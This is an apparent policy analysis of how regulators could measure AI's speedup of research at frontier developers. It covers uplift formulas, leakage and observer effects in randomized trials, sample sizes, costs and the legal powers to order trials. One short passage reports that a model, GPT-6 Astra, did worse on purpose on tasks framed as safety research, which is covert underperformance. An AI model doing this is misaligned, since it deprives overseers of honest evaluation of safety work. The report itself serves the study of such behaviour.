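Kwa calculated an uplift of 2.8x from the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code, which is much higher than the 1.5x in the example above. Kwa's formula can be written as U = M^β, where U is researcher uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI.

Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits research. The uplift also depends heavily on β, which Kwa set to 0.5 because that was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. With 0.3 the uplift would be 1.9x, and with 0.7 it would be 4.3x.

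The estimate depends much less on how easily additional code can make up for a lack of other work. An eightfold increase in code could come from AI making coding 23 times as fast while researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it, because other work is holding them back. It could also come from AI making coding 4.8 times as fast while they spend 83% of their time on it. Kwa's more general formula gives an uplift of about 2.8x in the first case and 2.9x in the second.

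A trial's result is harder to convert into overall uplift. If a trial found that AI made coding eight times as fast, the same formula would give an uplift of anywhere from 2.2x to 4.5x under the same range of assumptions. To narrow that range, a regulator would need to know how researchers divided their time before and after AI. Kwa therefore considers the amount of code a better guide to overall uplift than coding speed, if one had to choose.

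The main objection is that much of the added code may be needlessly long or barely useful. If someone spends an hour on code that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the code is presumably worth at least an hour of their time, but it may be worth no more than that. Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's 2025 trial, suggested that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase would then be closer to 2.5x than 8x, and the formula would give an uplift of only 1.6x.

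Kwa considers an uplift below 2x unlikely and settles on about 2.5x from coding agents alone. AI probably helps with other work too, and if it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.8x estimate would rise to 3.2x. Greenblatt is more skeptical, with a low-confidence guess of around 1.55x for Anthropic when Redwood Research published the post about Mythos Preview. The two estimates refer to slightly different periods, but they differ mostly because outsiders know so little about the value of the additional code.

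Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift can fit with Anthropic's April statement that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace, because a given uplift produces a smaller research acceleration. With an exponent of 0.55, the formula for research acceleration converts an uplift of 2.5x to 1.7x and an uplift of 2.8x to 1.8x. Including the contribution of larger training runs would lower both results further. Anthropic also made its statement before most of the quarter in which the eightfold increase occurred.

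Anthropic has not published its method, so this is only a plausible explanation. It also depends on the exponent. At 0.7, an uplift of 2.8x would mean a research acceleration of about 2.1x, and the two claims would be harder to reconcile. An ordinary productivity trial can't determine the exponent, because it varies access to AI, not computing power. To estimate it, a company would have to give some teams more computing power than others and compare their progress.

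## Contamination between groups and the effects of being observed

Even with well-chosen tasks, a trial can give a misleading result if AI helps people in the comparison group, or if people work differently because they are in a trial. An engineer who has to work without AI may run a script that a colleague's agent wrote, and may also work harder than usual because someone is recording the screen. Both problems are likely to be worse inside an AI developer than among the volunteers METR studied, because the developer's staff share code and computers and have a common interest in the result.

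### The assumption of no interference

Each task in a trial has two possible completion times, one with AI and one without, and the experimenters only ever see one of them. They estimate the missing times from the tasks in the other arm. That works if the time a task takes depends only on its own assignment:

Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

Here Yᵢ is the time for task i, and each z is 1 if the draw allowed AI for that task and 0 if it did not. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. Without it, a task has no single time "without AI." A trial with 20 tasks has about a million possible draws, and the task could take a different time under each.

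A regulator wants to compare a company where everyone uses AI with the same company where nobody does. In a trial, people use AI for only about half of the work, so the regulator observes neither case. If the two halves affect each other, the difference between them can be larger or smaller than the company-wide difference.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish spillover, where AI helps the comparison group indirectly through colleagues or shared methods, from contamination, where members of the comparison group use the forbidden tools themselves. Many people use "contamination" for both. One interviewee expected more cheating in these trials than in a drug trial, where patients in the comparison group probably can't get the drug.

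### How leakage shrinks a speedup

Suppose a task takes eight hours without AI and four with it, a true speedup of 2x. If a quarter of the tasks in the no-AI arm get the full benefit of AI anyway, the average in that arm falls to seven hours and the measured speedup to 1.75x. In general:

measured speedup = s − L × (s − 1)

Here s is the true speedup and L is the share of no-AI tasks that AI has reached.

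| Share of no-AI tasks that AI reaches | Measured speedup if the truth is 2x | Measured speedup if the truth is 10x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2x | 10x |
| 10% | 1.9x | 9.1x |
| 25% | 1.75x | 7.75x |
| 50% | 1.5x | 5.5x |

Experimenters who know the share of no-AI tasks in which people used AI anyway can calculate the true speedup from the measured one. In METR's 2025 trial, recordings showed forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 no-AI tasks. At that rate, a true speedup of 2x would still be measured as about 1.94x.

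However, people are most likely to break the rule on the tasks where AI would save them the most time. Suppose the no-AI arm has nine four-hour tasks and one 44-hour task, and AI would halve the time each takes. If someone secretly uses AI on the long task, the measured speedup falls from 2x to 1.45x, even though the rule was broken on only one task in ten. Recordings also can't show whether a colleague's advice came from an AI system.

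### How the arms mix inside an AI developer

Both arms start from the same code, much of which AI wrote, and changes to that code during the trial can affect both arms. If an engineer in the AI arm has an agent speed up a slow set of tests, the tests also run faster for everyone in the no-AI arm, and the measured speedup from AI comes out too low. Poor AI code can make the measured speedup too high, because engineers who have to read long, confusing code by hand may lose more time than colleagues who can ask an AI system to explain it.

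Conversation also spreads the benefits of AI to the no-AI arm, which lowers the measured speedup. Someone in that arm might ask a colleague why a training run failed, and the colleague might ask an agent and pass on the answer within minutes. Paskov and colleagues list workplaces among the settings where such exchanges are most likely. Code review can raise the measured speedup instead. If engineers with AI submit twice as many changes, their colleagues without AI spend more of the week reviewing them and finish less of their own work. Recording the hours for each task separately would avoid this error, but counting what each person finishes in a week would not.

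When the same person works both with and without AI, what they learn using AI on one task can help them on a later task without it. The developers in METR's 2025 trial chose the order of their tasks after the tasks had been randomly assigned, and sometimes worked on several at once. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether the order affected the result. In the later trial, according to METR, some developers often did unrelated work while an agent was running. If that work was a no-AI task, the interruptions could have slowed it down and made AI look more helpful.

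Competition for computing power can make AI seem to increase research output when the company as a whole gains nothing. Suppose ten researchers share computers that can run 100 experiments a day. Without AI, each wants to run ten, which uses all the capacity. A trial gives AI to five of the researchers, who now want to run 20 each. The group now wants 150 experiments a day, so the company lets each researcher run only two-thirds of the number they want. Researchers with AI run about 13 a day and the others about seven, so AI seems to have doubled the number of experiments. But if all ten had AI, they would still run only 100 a day between them.

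AI agents built into ordinary tools are the hardest to remove. METR's no-AI tasks still allowed search engines, some of which use AI. At a frontier developer, agents may also review code, answer questions in chat and monitor training runs. If these agents stay on, the measured speedup understates AI's full effect. Turning them off can overstate it, because the human help they replaced may no longer exist. One OpenAI team, for example, has dropped its help sessions.

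Leaked help makes the measured speedup lower than the true one, but competition for computers and time lost to reviews can make it higher. A regulator therefore can't treat the result as a lower bound without knowing which of these effects was larger.

### Assigning whole teams

If everyone on a team is in the same arm, most advice and much of the shared code stay within that arm. However, the estimate is less precise, because a company has far fewer teams than tasks to randomize.

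*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a 2024 experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in which 791 employees each spent a day developing an idea for their own business unit. The experiment randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then graded the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

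| Condition | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 higher |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 higher |

AI improved individuals' work by 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread) but pairs' work by only about 0.15, a difference that could have arisen by chance. AI may have given people working alone some of the help a colleague would have given them. A trial that assigned AI only to individuals would therefore probably overstate its value in a company where people work in teams.

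The organizers took care to keep the conditions apart. They told participants only that each would get a personalized version of the workshop, so nobody knew that other conditions existed. They put the members of a pair in touch only once both had turned up. Some latecomers and senior staff who had not been part of the random draw worked in separate sessions.

Pairing people also reduced the amount of data in the experiment. The 309 people who worked alone produced 309 proposals, while the 482 people in pairs produced only 241. If one member of a pair didn't show up, the organizers had to move the other to an individual condition.

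This separation was possible because the participants were mostly strangers who met online for a day and shared no code. Research teams at an AI developer use one another's software and data for months. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other would stop much of the mixing within teams but not between them.

### Other ways to keep the arms apart

A company could instead switch a whole department between periods with and without AI, in random order. Everyone would have AI or lack it at the same time, so people working without it couldn't use new AI results from colleagues who had it. But a tool that an agent built during a period with AI would still work in a later period without it, which would lower the measured speedup. Excluding the first few days after each switch would remove short-lived effects but not the effect of a permanent tool.

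People also plan around the switches. Suppose a team finishes five tasks in a week without AI and ten in a week with it. If it spends a day of each no-AI week preparing instructions for its agents, it might finish four tasks that week and 11 the next. The measured speedup would be 2.75x instead of 2x, even though the team finishes 15 tasks either way. Hiding the schedule until the last moment would make this harder but would disrupt people's work.

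If each arm worked on its own copy of the code, an agent's improvements would stay within the AI arm. Both copies would start from the same version, and the company would merge them after the trial. The longer the copies stay separate, the more conflicting changes someone will have to resolve. Both copies would also still contain the AI-written code that was there at the start.

The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and monitoring to stop direct use of AI. They also proposed an amnesty after the study, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty and the researchers could exclude their data. Excluding them would bring back a selection effect, because the people who cheat may be the ones AI helps most. It is safer to keep them in their assigned arm and use their answers to estimate L in the formula above.

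An AI developer can enforce a ban on AI use more easily than most experimenters, since it runs the models and can check which accounts used them. It would still miss someone using a competitor's model on their phone. Strong rewards for fast work would make cheating more tempting, but without any rewards people may not work as hard as they normally do.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost in realism | Cost in precision |
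|---|---|---|---|
| Whole teams | Most mixing within a team | Low if the teams already exist | High, because there are few teams |
| Alternating periods | Sharing AI results with colleagues in the other arm | Moderate, because people plan around the switches | Moderate to high, because weeks differ and some days drop out |
| Separate code copies | Use of the other arm's new code | High, because teams normally build on each other's work | Low, though combining the copies takes time |
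| Access blocks | Direct use of forbidden tools | High if they also remove ordinary tools | Low |

None of these prevents the arms from competing for computing power, so the company would have to reserve a fixed amount for each. The most workable combination is probably to assign teams that share little code, block AI through company accounts and reserve computing power for each team.

Contamination would be easier to prevent in a trial comparing two models, because the company could set which model each account reaches. Leakage also distorts the result less when the true difference is small. If a new model gives a 1.25x speedup over the old one and a quarter of that benefit leaks to the other group, the measured speedup is still 1.19x.

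### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

The best-known warning about observing people at work comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. In 1924 the National Research Council began experiments there to find out whether better lighting raised productivity. The experimenters varied the light in rooms where women assembled electrical parts, and recorded the women's output. According to later textbook accounts, output rose after every change, even when the light became dimmer. Later experiments at the plant, which ended in 1932, varied rest breaks and working hours. Many people concluded that workers produce more when they know they are being studied, and this was named the Hawthorne effect in a 1953 textbook.

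Nobody had properly analyzed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and scholars believed the records no longer existed. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2011) reported that they had found the records and that the remarkable pattern described in textbooks was "entirely fictional."

The plant changed the lights on Sundays, when it was closed, so every new condition began on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays. But in a 2009 working paper, Levitt and List found the same rise on Mondays when the lights had not changed, because output was always very low on Saturdays. A developer that alternated weeks with and without AI could mistake a similar weekly pattern for an effect of AI if it compared the start of one week with the end of the last.

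The experimenters also continued in one room after they had stopped in two others. Output in the first room peaked at about 20% above its original level, but output also rose in the other two, so the 20% rise alone is not strong evidence of an effect.

Levitt and List did find weaker signs of a Hawthorne effect. After they allowed for trends and lighting, output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way, but the difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. Workers also responded more to changes in artificial light, which they knew the experimenters controlled, than to changes in daylight, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%. If being observed raised output by 4% in the no-AI arm alone, a true speedup of 2x would be measured as about 1.9x.

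The effect may be larger elsewhere. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) examined 19 studies of whether taking part in research changes behavior, and 12 found statistically significant evidence that it does. Pooling most of them gave an odds ratio of 1.17, meaning that if 50% of people would normally do something, about 54% would do it as part of a study. The randomized trials alone gave a smaller estimate, compatible with no effect. All but one of the studies were about health, and their methods differed so much that McCambridge and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about the size of the effect or when it occurs.

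### Watching, resentment, rivalry and hope

If being watched makes everyone work 10% faster, the measured speedup stays the same, because times in both arms fall by the same proportion. Observation may have similarly affected both arms of a 2015 trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) reports that vaccination rose in both arms while public health data showed a fall. The comparison between the arms could still have been fair, but the rise in either arm alone would have been misleading.

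Observing participants in a trial of AI could affect the arms differently. One developer in METR's 2025 trial wrote afterward that the screen recordings had ruled out distractions, because someone was always watching. On no-AI tasks, this developer just sat down and coded. Concentration can speed up all of a no-AI task but can't make an AI agent run faster, so observation might make AI look less useful than it normally is. But another participant, who often lingered on social media after the AI had finished, did this much less during the trial. Observation therefore removed some of the time normally lost when working with AI, which could make AI look more useful.

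Resentment can slow down people in the no-AI arm, which makes AI look better than it is. A developer in METR's later trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when you're used to taking an Uber. Hiding the other conditions from participants doesn't fully solve this. At Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy than those without it. They had all joined a company program to learn about generative AI, so those who didn't get to use it may have been disappointed even without knowing that others did.

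Rivalry has the opposite effect. Researchers call it the John Henry effect, after the railroad worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. An engineer who is proud of coding by hand might skip breaks to show that AI is unnecessary, which would make AI look less useful. Procter & Gamble gave separate prizes for the best proposals in each condition, so people without AI didn't have to beat those with it to win.

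Finally, participants may want the trial to come out a certain way. Someone who believes in the company's product may try harder on tasks done with AI, or remember spending fewer hours on them when filling in a time sheet. Someone who fears that a high figure would bring new restrictions may do the reverse, even without pressure from the company. Participants can also try to please the experimenters. Some developers in METR's 2025 trial said they had used AI more than they normally would because of the experiment, though AI slowed them down about as much as it slowed the others.

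Automatic time records would prevent reporting errors but not changes in effort. To detect those changes, a developer could compare the slowdown when people lose AI in the trial with the slowdown during an unplanned outage, much as Levitt and List compared workers' reactions to artificial light and to daylight. A much larger slowdown in the trial would suggest that people were reacting to the trial itself. The test would be rough, because people can put off difficult work during a short outage.

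### What blinding can and cannot hide

In a drug trial, patients usually can't tell whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, so their expectations are similar in both groups. But a programmer knows whether an AI agent is writing the code, and Paskov and colleagues report that blinding participants is often infeasible for this reason. They add that expectations are not always a source of error. If believing in AI makes people work with more energy every day, that is part of AI's effect on the company's pace. A regulator would want to exclude that effect only to learn what the model itself can do.

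Blinding is more feasible in a trial of two models. The company can put both behind the same interface, remove their names and give them the same response speed. Experienced users may still recognize a model by its style or mistakes, so the experimenters can ask participants at the end which model they had. If about 20 out of 40 guess correctly, the blinding probably worked, but if 30 do, many could tell the models apart. Hiding the model's identity would also prevent most resentment and rivalry, since nobody would know who had the better one.

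Graders and analysts in either kind of trial don't need to know which condition a piece of work came from. But they can sometimes tell from the work itself. At Procter & Gamble, proposals by individuals with AI were more than twice as long as those by individuals without it, so a grader could have guessed which were which. Automated tests of code avoid this problem, and for other work the experimenters can set a common length and format.

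The AI may also vary its own effort. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

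## Sample size and cost

METR's 2025 trial covered 246 tasks, and its confidence interval for AI's effect still ran from 2% to 39% more time. That was enough to show that programmers had misjudged AI, but a regulator would need a much more precise result to tell whether a company's speedup had gone from 1.5x to 1.8x. A large developer could easily afford the extra tasks. It would have more trouble finding enough separate teams and getting results before the next model comes out.

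### How many tasks a trial needs

The calculation starts from the interval in METR's trial. On a logarithmic scale, 2% to 39% more time becomes 0.020 to 0.329. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, where the standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance:

standard error = (0.329 − 0.020) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.079

A trial's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect it would probably find. "Probably" usually means 80% power: if the true effect is that large, 80 out of 100 such trials will produce an interval that excludes zero. This requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to exclude zero, plus 0.84 for the 80%). METR's standard error was 0.079, so its minimum detectable effect was 0.22, or a difference in time of about 25%. The trial found a smaller effect, 19%, but another trial of the same size would miss a true effect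 of 19% about four times in ten.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. To detect a speedup of R, a trial needs N tasks:

N = 246 × (2.8 × 0.079 / ln R)²

Comparing two trials takes more tasks, because each trial has its own error. Each trial then needs twice as many tasks as the formula gives, with R as the ratio of the two speedups. If the speedup rises from 1.5x to 1.8x, R is 1.2.

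| What the trial should detect | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Speedup of 1.05x | 5,000 |
| Speedup of 1.1x | 1,300 |
| Speedup of 1.25x | 240 |
| Speedup of 1.5x | 70 |
| Speedup of 2x | 25 |
| Rise from 1.5x to 1.8x between two trials | 720 in each |

If AI doubles people's speed, 25 tasks are enough to show that it helps. But a regulator probably already assumes that AI helps and wants to know how much. An estimate of 2x with an interval from 1.8x to 2.2x would take about 650 tasks.

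These numbers are based on the assumptions that half the tasks go to each arm, nobody drops out, tasks are independent, and AI changes the time each task takes by the same proportion. Another assumption is that, after allowing for the programmers' forecasts, task times vary as much as they did in 2025.

METR's later trial suggests that the numbers in the table may be too low. It had more than three times as many tasks, so its interval should have been a little over half as wide as the earlier trial's, but combining METR's results for returning developers and new recruits gives an interval about three-quarters as wide. Times may have varied more in this more mixed group, or METR may have calculated the intervals differently. If the larger spread is typical, every number should be about 75% higher, and detecting a speedup of 1.1x would take about 2,300 tasks.

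### The penalty for assigning whole teams

Each task is less informative when a company assigns whole teams to an arm, because work by people with the same codebase, the same manager and similar skills tends to be alike. The number of tasks has to rise by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of tasks per team, and ρ is the share of the variation in task times that comes from differences between teams. Suppose each team has six people who do five tasks each, so m is 30. The table shows what detecting a 1.1x speedup would require. The values of ρ are assumptions, but a developer could estimate the actual value from its records before a trial.

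| ρ | Design effect | Tasks | Teams | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,300 | 44 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 3,200 | 108 | 650 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 5,200 | 172 | 1,030 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 9,000 | 300 | 1,800 |

Running the trial for longer helps only up to a point. No matter how many tasks the teams complete, the trial can't provide more information than N independent tasks would, where N is the number of teams divided by ρ. With 20 teams and a ρ of 0.1, that limit is 200 tasks, so the trial couldn't reliably detect a speedup below about 1.28x however long it ran.

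### Trials inside large companies

Several large companies have already randomly assigned AI tools to their own programmers. The tools date from 2022 to 2024 and mostly completed or edited code as people typed, so the measured effects are weak evidence about today's agents. But the trials show that companies can randomize access. They also show how imprecise the results can be.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google in the summer of 2024. All 96 engineers were given the same task of adding a service for logging messages from a fictional product, starting from ten files and 474 lines of code. Half had to switch on three AI features in their code editor, and the other half had to switch them off. Google's software recorded how long they worked.

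Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, a speedup of about 1.27x. The confidence interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more. With a standard error of 0.14 on the logarithmic scale, the trial could reliably detect only speedups of about 1.5x or more.

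Google's trial was less precise than METR's mainly because it had fewer tasks. Each engineer did only one, so every additional task would have required another engineer and up to 90 minutes of training and questionnaires. METR's 16 programmers did an average of 15 tasks each. However, Google's result depends less on the habits of a few individuals.

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran larger experiments with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, to decide whether to adopt it. They later shared the data with Cui, Demirer and colleagues, who counted how many pull requests each developer completed per week (*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, 2025).

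| Company | Period | Developers | What the company randomized | Increase in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept. 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | Individuals and teams | 27% | 13% |
| Accenture | July to Dec. 2023 | 320 | Individuals | 18% | 19% |
| Manufacturer | Sept. to Oct. 2023 | 3,054 | Dates when teams got access | 54% | 43% |
| Combined | | 4,867 after exclusions | | 26% | 10% |

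The increases are for developers who used Copilot because the experiment gave them access. Even with nearly 5,000 developers, the combined estimate could reliably detect only increases of about 29% or more. METR's trial could detect a slightly smaller effect with 16 people.

Part of the reason is the choice of outcome. Microsoft's developers completed fewer than one pull request a week on average, and in most weeks a developer completed none. The sample included both full-time programmers and senior managers, who write little code. METR instead measured the time each task took, adjusted for difficulty.

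Many people also ignored the tool. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up, and two reminder emails months later raised this to only 42.5%. If 42.5% of one group use a tool and nobody in the other group does, the difference between the groups is 42.5% of the effect on users. Detecting it takes about 5.5 times as many people (1 / 0.425²) as if everyone in the first group used it. An AI developer would have little trouble getting people to use AI, but if people in the no-AI arm used it anyway, that would shrink the difference and increase the required sample size in the same way.

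Ordinary business events also disrupted some experiments. Microsoft ended its experiment early because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access. Accenture abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. A regulator should therefore expect some required trials to fail, even if the company cooperates.

Cui and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, which relied partly on developers' own decisions about when to start using Copilot. It gave an increase of 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture, compared with 27% and 18% from random assignment. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the differences, but the simpler estimate was too low at one company and too high at the other, so a regulator would have had no consistent bias to correct for.

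### Whether a developer has enough researchers

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That includes sales, legal and other staff who do no AI research. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,300 are researchers and engineers whose work a trial could cover.

If each participant does five tasks, detecting a speedup of 1.1x takes 265 people, or about a quarter of the eligible staff. A trial that randomized tasks would therefore be feasible, and the company could choose different people for each trial. If it randomized whole teams instead of tasks, with a ρ of 0.1, the same trial would need all the eligible staff.

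Teams are a realistic option only if the regulator can accept a rougher answer. Detecting a speedup of 1.5x would take about ten teams at the same ρ. A few more would be safer, since the formula is unreliable for so few teams and one unusual team could change the result.

Results for part of the company are less precise. If the company has 100 safety researchers and each does five tasks, the trial could detect a speedup of about 1.17x or more among them. Comparing their speedup with that of other researchers is harder. With 500 tasks from each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference only if one speedup was at least about 1.25 times the other, such as 1.5x for safety researchers and 1.9x for the rest. A smaller gap could still matter if it lasted for years.

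### What a trial would cost

The main cost to the company is staff time. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the average cost of an Anthropic employee at $107,000 per month, or about $620 an hour for a 40-hour week. Most of that is stock. IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing, gives stock pay as $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion quarterly bill. Without stock, the average would be about $220 an hour. Researchers may cost more than the average employee.

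The company would have paid for most of the participants' work anyway, so the trial costs only the additional hours. The estimate below is for 1,300 tasks, half of them done without AI. Every figure in the middle column except the hourly cost of staff is an assumption.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slower work on 650 no-AI tasks | Two hours each without AI, one hour with it; $620 an hour | $400,000 |
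| Forecasts and time records | 15 minutes for each of the 1,300 tasks; $620 an hour | $200,000 |
| Running the trial | Four people for a year, at $300,000 each | $1.2 million |
| Reserved computing power that goes unused | $100 per task | $130,000 |
| Total | | About $1.9 million |

This is about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on staff in one quarter. METR's 2025 trial was much cheaper to staff. Its programmers worked about 490 hours, so at $150 an hour their pay came to roughly $74,000.

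The estimate depends heavily on how long tasks take without AI. If the tasks on a company's list take an hour with AI, and AI makes people ten times as fast, each no-AI task takes ten hours instead of two. The cost in the first row of the table then rises from $400,000 to about $3.6 million. A time limit on no-AI tasks would keep the cost down, but some tasks would then have to be recorded as unfinished.

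An hour of research may also be worth more to the company than it costs. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over 12 months, or about $3,200 an hour. At that rate, the time in the first two rows would cost about $3.1 million instead of $600,000. This is a crude upper estimate, because most revenue in a given year comes from staff's past work and from the computers that run the models.

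The delay to research depends on who takes part. Spread over 265 people, the 650 hours of extra work come to less than half a day each. If they all fell on a single team of 20 people preparing a major training run, each person would lose most of a week, and thousands of expensive chips might sit idle. A regulator could let a company postpone the trial for such a team, but the company should have to request this before the random draw so that it can't remove teams after learning their assignments.

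### Lessons from a biology trial

The closest example of a large trial for AI policy is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI helps beginners carry out the laboratory steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

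Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the result was compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Measures of partial progress were more informative: the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A trial of AI research would also have too few successes to estimate AI's effect precisely if it asked people to finish a difficult project and recorded only whether they succeeded.

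One of the organizers described the trial's cost and staffing in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by METR and by GovAI, an AI policy research organization. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology benchmarks. The organizer considered money less of an obstacle than finding skilled staff, especially people to run operations. Four people had to focus on the trial for more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants.

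The staffing problem probably applies to trials of AI research too. Someone would have to check tasks, enforce the rules and deal with dropouts at several companies at once, and a regulator would compete with those companies for capable people. A permanent team could reuse its procedures, which is why the organizer expects later biology trials to take less time. The organizer also notes that most of the costs are fixed, so testing an additional model adds little to the total.

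The point about money applies less well to trials of AI research. The biology participants could have spent up to about 24,000 hours in the laboratory. At $620 an hour, the same amount of time from Anthropic's staff would cost nearly $15 million. Trials of AI research are affordable only because the tasks can be short and most of the work is useful to the company.

### Whether results would arrive in time

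AI companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, which is too short for most trials. Four frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a software company, lists three Anthropic releases that affected the company's programmers: Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The first two were each the latest model for only two or three months.

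| Trial | Start | Results published | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2024 | October 2024 | 4 months |
| METR's first trial | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| METR's second trial | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Biology trial | June 2025 | February 2026 | 8 months |

At that pace, a newer model would have replaced the tested one before any of these trials produced results. The times don't include preparation, which took most of a year for the biology trial.

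A required trial could be much faster, because participants could easily complete five tasks of one to two hours each within two weeks. If a permanent team had already written the instructions and the analysis code, it might report to the regulator two weeks later. The trial could also begin before the model's public release, though participants would still be learning to use the model.

The organizer of the biology trial suggests running trials about every six months, rather than for every model, to check the quicker tests that companies use at each release. This assumes that a company can correct a mistake afterward, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it has already released. Research is harder to reverse, because if a trial shows in December that a company passed a limit in July, the regulator can slow further work but the company keeps what it learned in between.

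Testing less often also makes change easier to detect. If the speedup rises from 1.5x to 1.8x in three months and keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach about 2.2x after six months. Quarterly trials would need about 720 tasks each to detect the change from one trial to the next, while half-yearly trials would need about 180. Over a year, that is 2,880 tasks compared with 360.

Twice a year is therefore a reasonable default for a developer of Anthropic's size. The regulator could also reserve the right to order an extra trial if the company's monthly data show a sudden rise, provided the team that runs the trials stays in place between rounds.

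## Whether a regulator could order and enforce such trials

A regulator would need legal authority to order trials twice a year, and no law now in force in the US or the EU clearly grants it. Most existing rules let governments collect information that companies already have, and a few let them send in assessors. Ordering a new experiment goes further, because the company would have to make some of its staff work without a tool they rely on.

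A regulator with a right to company data could read Anthropic's full staff surveys. If it also had assessors inside the company, it could interview researchers and check computing records, as METR did with Anthropic's permission. But it would still have no comparison group if the company had never assigned work at random.

### Laws already passed

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It doesn't require productivity trials, though the state might learn of one that a company ran for such an assessment. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and a similar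 one in Illinois, as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, argues in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that these laws leave developers "grading their own homework."

The EU AI Act comes closer to giving a regulator this power. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for severe risks using state-of-the-art methods. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists "human uplift studies" among the methods a developer could use, though these usually test whether a model helps people do something dangerous, such as making a weapon. The Commission could argue that a proper evaluation of self-improvement risk includes a productivity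 trial. But the code does not require that method, and the Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market.

US federal law has mostly dealt with AI that the government itself uses. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains that federal agencies must test high-impact AI systems before using them and monitor them afterward. These duties cover how well a product works for the agency, not how much it helps the vendor's researchers. President Biden's 2023 executive order went further and directed the Commerce Department to require developers of high-risk models to share their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

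### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal bills in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Going by that comparison, none would require a productivity trial.

| Law or bill | Closest power to ordering a trial | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
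| SB 53 (California) | Summaries of the company's own risk assessments | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Model evaluations by the Commission or its experts | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Checks by independent verification organizations | July version in committee, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release, with independent verification | New Senate bill |
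| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |

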